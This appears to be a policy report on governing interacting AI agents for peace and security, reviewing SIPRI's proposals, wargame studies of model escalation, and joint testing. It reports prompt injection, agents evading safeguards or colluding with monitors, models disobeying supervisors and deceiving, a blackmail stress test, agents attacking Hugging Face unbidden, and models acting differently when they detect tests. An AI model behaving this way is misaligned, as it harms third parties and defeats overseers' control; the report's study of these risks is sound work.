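# Governing interacting AI agents for international peace and security: the instruments proposed and when to use them

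## Interacting AI agents and the instruments states could use

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then plans and acts towards it with little human direction, using software tools or other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can take a request such as "find out why this server keeps failing and fix it", break it into steps, run programs, read the results, change its plan and carry on for hours. Companies and governments are deploying agents, which have begun to interact with one another as well as with people. Some researchers in arms control and AI safety think these interactions could lead to harm between states.

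Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, find no universally accepted definition of agentic AI and treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic when its surroundings and goals are more complex, it executes more on its own, and it adapts better. Autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, is a lower bar, and even a thermostat has some. They also stress that today's agents pursue goals that people set, so whoever deploys one is delegating. The engineering may matter less to diplomats than what these systems can do. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute for delegates to the General Assembly's First Committee, identifies their ability to act independently and interact with each other as the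 crucial point.

*Before it's too late: Why a world of interacting AI agents demands new safeguards* (2025), an essay by Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is about that second capacity. SIPRI held a follow-up webinar, *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, on 15 October 2025. According to the essay, older autonomous systems followed known rules, while current agents rely on large language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Their workings are hard to inspect, and the same input does not always produce the same output.

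### How agents come to interact

Delegation is the most deliberate way agents come to interact. Someone with a large task may split it among several agents because the parts must run at the same time, because the whole is too complex for one agent, or because the others can continue if one fails. These reasons come from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than 40 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. Agents can also delegate to other agents, and Rickli and Knappe expect these chains of delegation to grow more complex.

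Agents also interact because they use the same services, such as a booking site, a market, a communications network or a road. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. This helps the user, but if many people have such an assistant, restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody means to keep.

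Another kind of interaction is negotiation, in which agents bargain for people or organisations with different interests. The same survey predicts that AI systems will act as advisers or negotiators in high-stakes military decisions. The last kind is attack and defence, in which one agent probes a network that another agent guards. Neither operator has arranged this encounter, and each has reasons to hide how its agent works.

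Commercial and military pressures encourage more contact between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents that act and adapt without waiting for a human have an advantage over systems that wait. The more widely people deploy these agents, the more often they will interact. Software is also easy to copy, so one expensive training run can supply millions of instances. A group of agents may therefore consist largely of near-duplicates with the same weaknesses.

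### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Interaction risk is the risk of harm that arises from how agents affect one another, even if each behaves acceptably alone. Most AI safety work addresses the alignment problem, which is how to get a single system to do what its user intends. Hammond and colleagues give three reasons why solving this problem would not eliminate interaction risk. First, two agents can be perfectly faithful to users whose interests clash. Second, errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Third, a group of agents can acquire capabilities or goals that no one can ascribe to any single member.

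In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who adopts an equilibrium strategy secures a guaranteed payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore perfect such a player alone. Most interactions between agents offer no such guarantee. For example, suppose two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, and each receives a payoff of 1 if they keep to the same side (both left or both right) and 0 if they do not. A car that always keeps left will pass every test among cars that keep left. If it meets a car that always keeps right, both score 0, even though an inspector who examined either car alone would find no fault. Hammond and colleagues produced such a failure with language models trained on American and Indian rules for giving way to emergency vehicles. The models blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes.

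The safeguards that AI companies already use each protect one company's product and don't address how different companies' agents interact. SIPRI's essay lists them: training models to refuse harmful requests, having a second model check an agent's intended action before it runs, firewalls, and live monitoring with circuit breakers. A circuit breaker halts or slows automated action when it crosses a set threshold, usually so that a human can review it. To test how its agent behaves with rivals' agents, a laboratory would need access to those agents, and the essay found no framework that required or enabled laboratories to run such tests.

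Public rules have a similar gap. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default, and interaction between agents is not one of them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, lists the four as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

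Single-agent safety is still useful, because an agent that resists trickery is also harder to turn against other agents. Contact between agents could also have benefits, and Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could mediate disputes, monitor agreements, and perhaps avoid some of the errors of judgement that lead people into war. But a good result for each agent alone is not enough to draw a conclusion about the group. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a similar point in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He says that agents become harder to anticipate once they interact, and adds that it is "a bit early days".

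### Four routes to harm, and a rival scheme

SIPRI's essay describes four ways in which interacting agents could threaten peace and security.

The paper describes malicious exploitation as highly likely. In this kind of attack, a state or criminal group interferes with the exchanges between agents. One technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read so that the agent gives secrets to someone it should not trust. Each additional connection between agents gives the attacker another place to interfere.

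Coordination between agents can fail without an attacker. In a hypothetical example from the essay, a group of agents runs a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens. The agents operating the equipment fail to coordinate on how to uphold the biosafety standards, and a pathogen escapes.

Agents with conflicting goals can escalate a conflict between states even when they work exactly as intended. For example, one state might deploy an agent to break into networks while another deploys an agent to protect them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive and complex attacks get it further, and the defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Each adjustment prompts the other side to adjust in turn, which can draw the two states into a cyber conflict with real-world consequences.

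The last route is emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that appears in a group of agents but not when its members are tested singly. The essay warns that large numbers of agents might learn from their interactions how to get round the safeguards that developers placed on each of them. This is the least settled of the four routes. Some emergent behaviour is welcome, such as a new skill at spotting malware, and one piece of the essay's evidence, a stress test in which Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail, involved a single model rather than a group.

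In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues instead derive three failure modes from the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. They define the modes as follows.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Their objectives must be identical, as when they win or lose as a team, so agents that each try to win the same prize for themselves do not qualify.

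*Conflict* is any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. The definition is deliberately wide and covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. In the cyber case, suppose, for illustration, that each state values mutual restraint at 3 and mutual escalation at 1, while a state that escalates against a restrained opponent gets 4 and the opponent gets 0. Each state then does better by escalating, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Two competent agents will therefore both escalate and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

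*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and harmful to a third party. The standard example is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, which can happen without anyone intending it.

The survey identifies seven risk factors that underlie the three failure modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

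Two of SIPRI's routes correspond directly to failure modes in this scheme: failed coordination is miscoordination, and conflicting goals lead to conflict. Malicious exploitation falls under the risk factor of multi-agent security, because it depends more on the agents' vulnerabilities than on their aims. Emergent behaviour corresponds partly to emergent agency and partly to collusion, which has no route of its own in the essay. SIPRI's list is better for briefing a ministry, since officials can picture how each route unfolds. The three failure modes are more useful for choosing a remedy, because they separate cases that need different ones.

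Where agents miscoordinate, a shared convention may be enough, since nobody gains by breaking it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating. They don't predict this for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' objectives and where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. An agreement to avoid conflict has to hold even when each side is tempted to cheat, and better communication between agents could even make collusion worse. According to the survey, a remedy that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or that rewrites the agents' objectives, will probably fail where self-interested developers build the agents independently, which is an important limitation internationally.

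The Cooperative AI Foundation published the survey and funded the SIPRI essay, and two of the survey's authors, Alan Chan and Joel Leibo, spoke at SIPRI's webinar. Because of these ties, the two works' agreement on the diagnosis should count for less than agreement between independent works would.

### What the SIPRI essay proposes

The essay offers six measures, most of them in a phrase or a sentence.

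| Proposal | What it involves | Route to harm it bears on most (inferred from the diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Secure, neutral sandboxes in which models from different providers can interact | Failed coordination; emergent behaviour |
| Control of access to agents' networks | Limits on access to the communication networks that agents use | Malicious exploitation |
| Communication protocols | Common rules for messages from agent to agent | Failed coordination |
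| Agent identifiers | A unique ID for each agent | Malicious exploitation |
| Monitoring agents | "Regulatory agents" that watch other agents, with the risk that watcher and watched collude | Emergent behaviour |
| A "social contract" | Behavioural norms that guide and constrain how agents treat one another | Conflicting goals; failed coordination |

A sandbox is a test environment where agents can interact without reaching real systems. An agent identifier is a verifiable label that links an agent to its operator, developer or permissions.

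SIPRI suggests possible coordinators only for shared testing: the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It suggests none for the other measures on its list. Almost all the measures apply to agents and their networks, and very few concern what governments should promise or tell one another. SIPRI also asks that existing international talks on AI take up the subject, and reminds governments and companies that they can choose not to deploy agents in sensitive fields such as defence. It urges quick action because the window for action (the period in which states can still adopt a measure without great difficulty, before deployment makes habits, interfaces and interests hard to change) may soon close.

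### Four families of instrument

Governments can respond with four kinds of instrument: norms, confidence-building measures, deployment standards and escalation management. Diplomats have so far done little to adapt any of them to AI agents. Bruun and colleagues judge that many of the intergovernmental conversations about AI and peace in 2025 were still exploratory, focused on terminology and identifying concerns. SIPRI reported that agentic AI had its own panel at the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain, but this only put the topic on the agenda.

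A norm is a shared expectation about how states, or the agents they use, should behave. It may be politically binding without being legally binding. Norms between agents are distinct from norms between states, and a state could follow the latter even if its agents ignored the former. SIPRI's "social contract" would govern conduct between agents, and Hammond and colleagues say that designed norms of this sort must be legible, enforceable and good for all parties. An example of a norm between states is the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, on which the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has reached consensus.

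Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps such as notification, information exchange or a hotline that lower the chance that states misread each other. The UNIDIR study *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces their modern form to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and agreed in 1972 to notify each other of naval exercises. In 1975, 35 states adopted the Helsinki Final Act, which included voluntary notice and observation of major military activities. Later agreements added verification and on-site inspection. In 2013, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted CBMs for cyberspace. One early measure was to exchange lists of national terminology, because states feared misunderstanding each other's words. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around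 Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Romansky, 2025) presents CBMs as a toolbox for military AI, where global talks have deadlocked.

The confidence-building measures (CBMs) proposed for AI come mainly from cyber and military-AI diplomacy. Nobody designed them for interacting agents, and the SIPRI essay does not propose any. Puscas found in 2024 that states had not yet discussed at length, in any multilateral forum, what CBMs for any kind of AI should contain. Existing CBMs may also suit interacting agents poorly because they correct one government's mistaken belief about what another intends. When two agents drive each other into a spiral, there may be no intention on either side to explain, and officials may know little more than their counterparts about what happened. An incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns or questions another about a serious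 AI incident, could still help them establish whether either side intended it.

A deployment standard is a technical or organisational requirement that an agent or its operator must meet before and during use. Four of SIPRI's proposals would probably be implemented as standards: access controls, communication protocols, identifiers and monitoring. Unlike norms among states, standards can bind private developers directly, and they can specify what an agent must do when it encounters an unfamiliar agent. Their weakness is incomplete coverage. According to Bruun and colleagues, most major Western AI companies had signed the EU's code as of January 2026, but Meta had refused, xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had endorsed it.

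Escalation management means rules and mechanisms that stop an exchange of actions from growing into a larger conflict. This family of instruments is the most relevant to SIPRI's cyber scenario, but the essay says only that the spiral could follow "unless proper human oversight and escalation-management protocols are applied" and doesn't specify what those protocols would contain. UNIDIR notes that systems at "machine speed" can make and carry out coordinated decisions faster than human operators can observe and respond, so a rule that relies on an officer noticing the early exchanges may take effect only after many more have occurred. Circuit breakers are one answer because they act automatically. However, each of those that AI companies now run monitors only one company's agents, and stopping a spiral between two states' agents would require a mechanism on both sides.

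## Judging the risk: what experiments and incidents show

Evidence about interaction risk comes from three sources: crisis simulations in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary states, studies of groups of models playing simpler games, and incidents since late 2025 in which agents caused harm outside the laboratory. The crisis simulations are the most relevant to war and peace, but they are also the easiest to read too much into.

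### The 2024 escalation study and its successors

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame with eight invented nations, each played by a language model. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike, and could message the others. Another model then summarised the consequences.

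The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. They used three starting situations (no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination of model and situation ten times, for 150 runs. In each run, one model played all eight nations.

To measure escalation, the researchers sorted actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. De-escalation scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation that opens peace talks and makes two shows of force on the same day scores −2 + 4 + 4 = 6. The weights, which make one nuclear strike count as much as 15 acts of posturing, are a judgement, and the researchers also reported results on two other scales.

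All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start in every condition, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most. With no initial crisis, it went from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (misreported in the paper as 256%). In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps. Military capacity grew under every model.

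Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions for GPT-4-Base, compared with about 0.2% or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2. This suggests that safety training makes a large difference.

Developers have long since replaced these models, and Rivera and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept. It is also limited as evidence of interaction risk. The scores do not separate escalation caused by the agents provoking one another from escalation each model would have chosen anyway. And because one model played every nation, the study could not show what happens when different companies' agents interact.

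Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They repeated the scenario without an initial crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each setting ten times. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. A short instruction to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

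Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation in these games depends on settings that a user can change. But all eight nations received the same treatment, so the experiment did not test a restrained agent against an unrestrained one. A government could face that situation, because it can tell its own agents, but not its adversary's, to look for ways to de-escalate.

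A larger study by Xu and colleagues looked at agents that turn against their own side. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the study ran 14,400 simulations and found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive people, and that stronger reasoning often made this more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes what appears to be the same work, and reports that it covered 12 models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This is worrying, but it is mainly evidence of an alignment problem, since an agent that disobeys its supervisor is dangerous with or without other agents.

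### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then acted at the same time. Each side announced a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1000). Nuclear signalling, such as raising alert levels, began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and the threat of strategic strikes at 850. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers.

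At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic strikes. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

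The choice of opponent made a large difference to how far the games escalated. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, the game reached 575 on the escalation ladder when GPT-5.2 played Claude, and 850 when Claude played Gemini. A laboratory that tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would not have seen this escalation. This is the most useful result for judging interaction risk, although it rests on one game per pairing.

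GPT-5.2's restraint also led it to lose all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900. Payne takes this as a warning that a model may look safe under one set of conditions and act very differently under another. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

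The models' signals were unreliable once a crisis had escalated. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases at middle levels and 60% at high levels. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's signals early in a crisis would often underestimate how far it would go later.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that believed each other's threats finished their game in seven turns. His own results make this hard to accept as a general rule, since the two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but their game lasted 40 turns.

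Other critics have focused on the game's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate the game. According to the post, nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of being moved up one to three rungs on the escalation ladder. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three strategic wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower option, and the war ended the game before either side could react to the accident. Payne discloses this, but he also counts GPT-5.2 among the models that proved willing to reach the top of the ladder, which these cases do not show.

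The rule cannot explain most of the nuclear escalation. Even if all 46 accidents were among the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne analysed, about five in six would still have been deliberate. But opponents could not tell an accident from a deliberate act, so each accident may have provoked further escalation, and the 95% figure is probably somewhat too high. The post also notes that the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in at most 11% of its actions, which sounds much less alarming than 95% of games.

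### Asking the same question many times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models separate questions instead of having them play a game. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a think tank in Washington) and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied which state the model was advising and, in some cases, added sentences that raised the stakes. This produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

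In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ, and the researchers do not call it bias.

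These results differ from Payne's partly because the two studies count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. Suppose, for illustration, that each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike. The chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. An action that is rare in single answers can therefore become likely over a long crisis. Other possible reasons for the gap include the different models and scenarios, and the fact that players in a game respond to each other.

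The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts (42% for DeepSeek's model), a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave, which weakens conclusions drawn from Payne's single games or from an official's single trial of an agent.

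The language a model reasons in can also change its recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, shows that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. It also notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English. States will not all run their agents in the same language, so an agent that one government tested in English may behave differently when another government runs it in a different language.

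The main limitation of this benchmark is that the models do not interact. Each model answers one question and receives no reply. The benchmark can show that agents' tendencies in a crisis differ and are unstable, but not what happens when those agents interact.

### How realistic are the simulations?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a game played only by models is not really a wargame, because the purpose of a wargame is to study how people make decisions under pressure. Games between models can teach researchers about models, but not about how a president or a general would act.

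This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict human behaviour, but it matters less for interaction risk, which is about how the models behave. There are several reasons to doubt that an agent a government deploys would resemble the one in the game, which is the more important issue for that risk.

One possible explanation is that the models are reproducing what they have read. Panda and Reddie note that the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 but did not test it. If it is correct, the problem would remain, because an agent in a defence ministry would probably have learned from the same texts, but developers could reduce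 it with better training data.

The rules of the games also encourage aggression. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and game-like victory conditions, and every game produced a winner. An agent supporting a real government would not normally have such a clear goal, and its government would usually prefer an imperfect compromise to winning a nuclear war.

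Menus of fixed actions leave out much of diplomacy. Jensen and colleagues checked this by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions, which the original menu had not allowed. A simulation that offers only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" may therefore make models look less cooperative than they are.

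Simulated leaders may also be too rational. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame about Arctic defence, warns that AI adversaries can underrepresent leaders' psychology, regimes' incentives and political volatility. This could bias the results in either direction. Fear has sometimes made leaders more careful, as Payne suggests it did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but volatile politics can make a crisis worse.

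Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same scenarios, so their figures have no human baseline. Jensen and colleagues do, however, cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

For these reasons, the differences between conditions are more informative than the headline rates, which deserve little weight as forecasts. Across the studies, escalation varied with the model, opponent, deadline, prompt and country, and a government that deploys an agent in a crisis would control only some of these.

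### What groups of agents do

Experiments on larger groups resemble war less but test emergent behaviour more directly. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups of between 24 and 200 language-model agents. The agents met in random pairs, and each tried to choose the same name as its partner from a list. They remembered only their own recent meetings. Over many rounds, whole groups settled on a shared name, although nobody had told them to. SIPRI cites the experiment as evidence that models can develop social conventions without central coordination.

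The groups also developed preferences for certain names that the researchers could not find in individual agents, which closely fits the definition of emergent behaviour. But agreeing on a name is harmless, and the agents were rewarded for it, so the experiment does not show that agents would agree to get around their developers' safeguards, the danger SIPRI describes. SIPRI also mentions reports of two AI systems that invented their own language, which people mostly could not understand. That would make the agents harder to oversee, but it isn't evidence that they were trying to hide anything.

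A tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros shows how the mix of agents affects the outcome. Models played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which Payne calls catastrophic in hostile environments. Claude was more flexible. Similarly, GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's nuclear games left it open to exploitation. An abstract game with fixed payoffs differs greatly from a cyber operation, but it allows many more repetitions.

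The clearest experimental failure of coordination is still the blocked emergency vehicle in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The experiment involved no hostility or pressure to win, so the doubts about the nuclear games mostly don't apply. However, the researchers chose rules they knew were incompatible.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe judged that many real-world applications of agents were still experimental and that agents had proved rather limited in effectiveness. But agents had already been involved in at least one serious espionage case.

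In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model as an agent to carry out much of the work in an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The campaign shows that agents can already serve a state's intelligence aims. It is weaker evidence of interaction risk, because the danger came from the people directing the agents, not from how agents affected one another.

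In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to attack the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

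The breach is the strongest evidence so far that agents can act together in ways their developer did not intend. It does not prove that the group was necessary, since a single capable agent might have broken in alone. Because all the agents came from one developer, the case is also little guide to how rival companies' agents would behave. The delay in identifying the attacker should still worry governments. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government would have had a week to draw its own conclusions about who had attacked it before OpenAI could correct them.

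Repeated tests can show how often agents overstep their instructions, which a single incident cannot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one. A short trial could miss a problem this infrequent. If each run had an independent 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, a tester would see none in ten runs about 43% of the time. The count alone does not show whether contact between agents made such actions more likely.

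### Grading the four routes to harm

The table grades each of SIPRI's four routes by the best evidence for it.

| Route to harm | Grade | Best evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious exploitation | Observed in the world, in part | The 2025 espionage campaign | Whether attackers can do comparable harm by interfering with exchanges between agents |
| Failed coordination | Observed in experiments | The blocked emergency vehicles | How often it would happen in critical services |
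| Conflicting goals | Observed in experiments | The crisis simulations, especially Payne | Whether agents in real cyber operations would escalate in the same way |
| Emergent behaviour | Observed in the world | The Hugging Face breach | Whether agents from different developers would act together |

Malicious exploitation gets only a partial grade because SIPRI defines it narrowly. The attackers in the espionage campaign misused an agent, but they did not need to corrupt messages between someone else's agents. Failed coordination could get a higher grade if we counted the flash crash of 2010, which SIPRI cites as a precedent, but that crash involved trading algorithms, not agents built on language models.

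Emergent behaviour had the weakest evidence when SIPRI published its essay in 2025, but it now has the most striking real case. The grade applies only to agents acting together against their developer's intentions. SIPRI's larger fear, that agents from many sources will learn to collude at scale, is still conjecture.

None of these incidents involved agents of two opposing states. The espionage campaign had a state-sponsored group on only one side, and the Hugging Face breach was between two companies. A cyber spiral between states, of the kind SIPRI describes, is therefore still conjectural. But the public record may be incomplete, because governments rarely disclose their cyber operations, and two that had been through such a spiral might both prefer to keep it secret.

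## Testing agents from different developers together

All the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from one developer. To learn how they would behave among Google's or DeepSeek's agents, someone has to test them together, and a company cannot do this properly on its own. Like any researcher, it can pay for access to a rival's public models, but it doesn't have the rival's unreleased versions or the tools and instructions that turn a model into a working agent. If a test goes badly, the company can fix only its own agents.

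In early summer 2025, the rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). They looked for tendencies such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, but did not test how the two companies' models would interact. The companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models again in 2026, according to a report in The Information cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

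### What a shared test would involve

SIPRI's essay calls for secure, neutral sandboxes but doesn't explain how they would work. The best available template is a July 2025 agent-testing exercise in which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants divided the work. Singapore ran the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, France and Kenya contributed tasks, and participants translated the material and marked results in their own languages. The UK led a second strand on cyber skills. Each agent worked alone, so testing how agents interact would require changes to almost every stage of the design.

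Developers would first submit a fixed version of each agent, including the software and tools around the model. Results may depend heavily on this configuration, according to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Developers will not want to expose it. The agenda describes double-blind testing as a partial solution: the evaluator cannot read the model's parameters, and the developer does not know exactly which tests the evaluator runs. Testing rivals' agents together exposes more information, because the transcript of a negotiation reveals how both agents bargain. The host could show each developer only its own agent's messages, but then the developer might not be able to tell why an exchange failed. Releasing full transcripts only for failed runs would be a reasonable compromise.

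Armed forces are unlikely to submit their agents for joint testing. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). A government could use such an arrangement to test its own suppliers' agents together in secret. But it would not have its adversary's agent and would have to build a stand-in from public models. Testing against the stand-in could expose glaring faults, but finding none would be weak evidence about the real opponent.

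The host also has to keep the agents inside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) failed to do so in July 2026, when some agents in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. It noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and then paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests. A host that brings in several companies' agents would need these controls from the start.

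Containment makes the test less realistic. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tools, which only simulated their effects, so that an agent could "send" money without moving any. An artificial setting may also help a model realise that it is in a test. Singapore AISI reports that some advanced models now recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 commented so often on being in a test that Apollo's tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In a mixed test, one agent that recognised the sandbox could tell the rest. Hosts should therefore search the transcripts for such comments and report how often they occur.

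A host could adapt the scenarios from the 2025 exercise. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a malicious instruction. A third group asked for nothing harmful but was vague or risky, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with other contacts. In a mixed test, another company's agent could deliver the malicious instruction, and two agents could receive the same vague request and have to agree on what it meant. The exercise had no equivalent of SIPRI's cyber spiral, so a host would have to build one, with one agent attacking a simulated network and another defending it.

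Seah and colleagues measured the share of tasks that human markers judged an agent to have handled safely. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, so an agent could not pass by refusing everything. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, puts the better agent's highest pass rate in any language at only about 57%. The few best combinations of model and risk reached at most about 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation instead of action. The institutes warn that the models and topics also differed between the two exercises and that the dataset was small.

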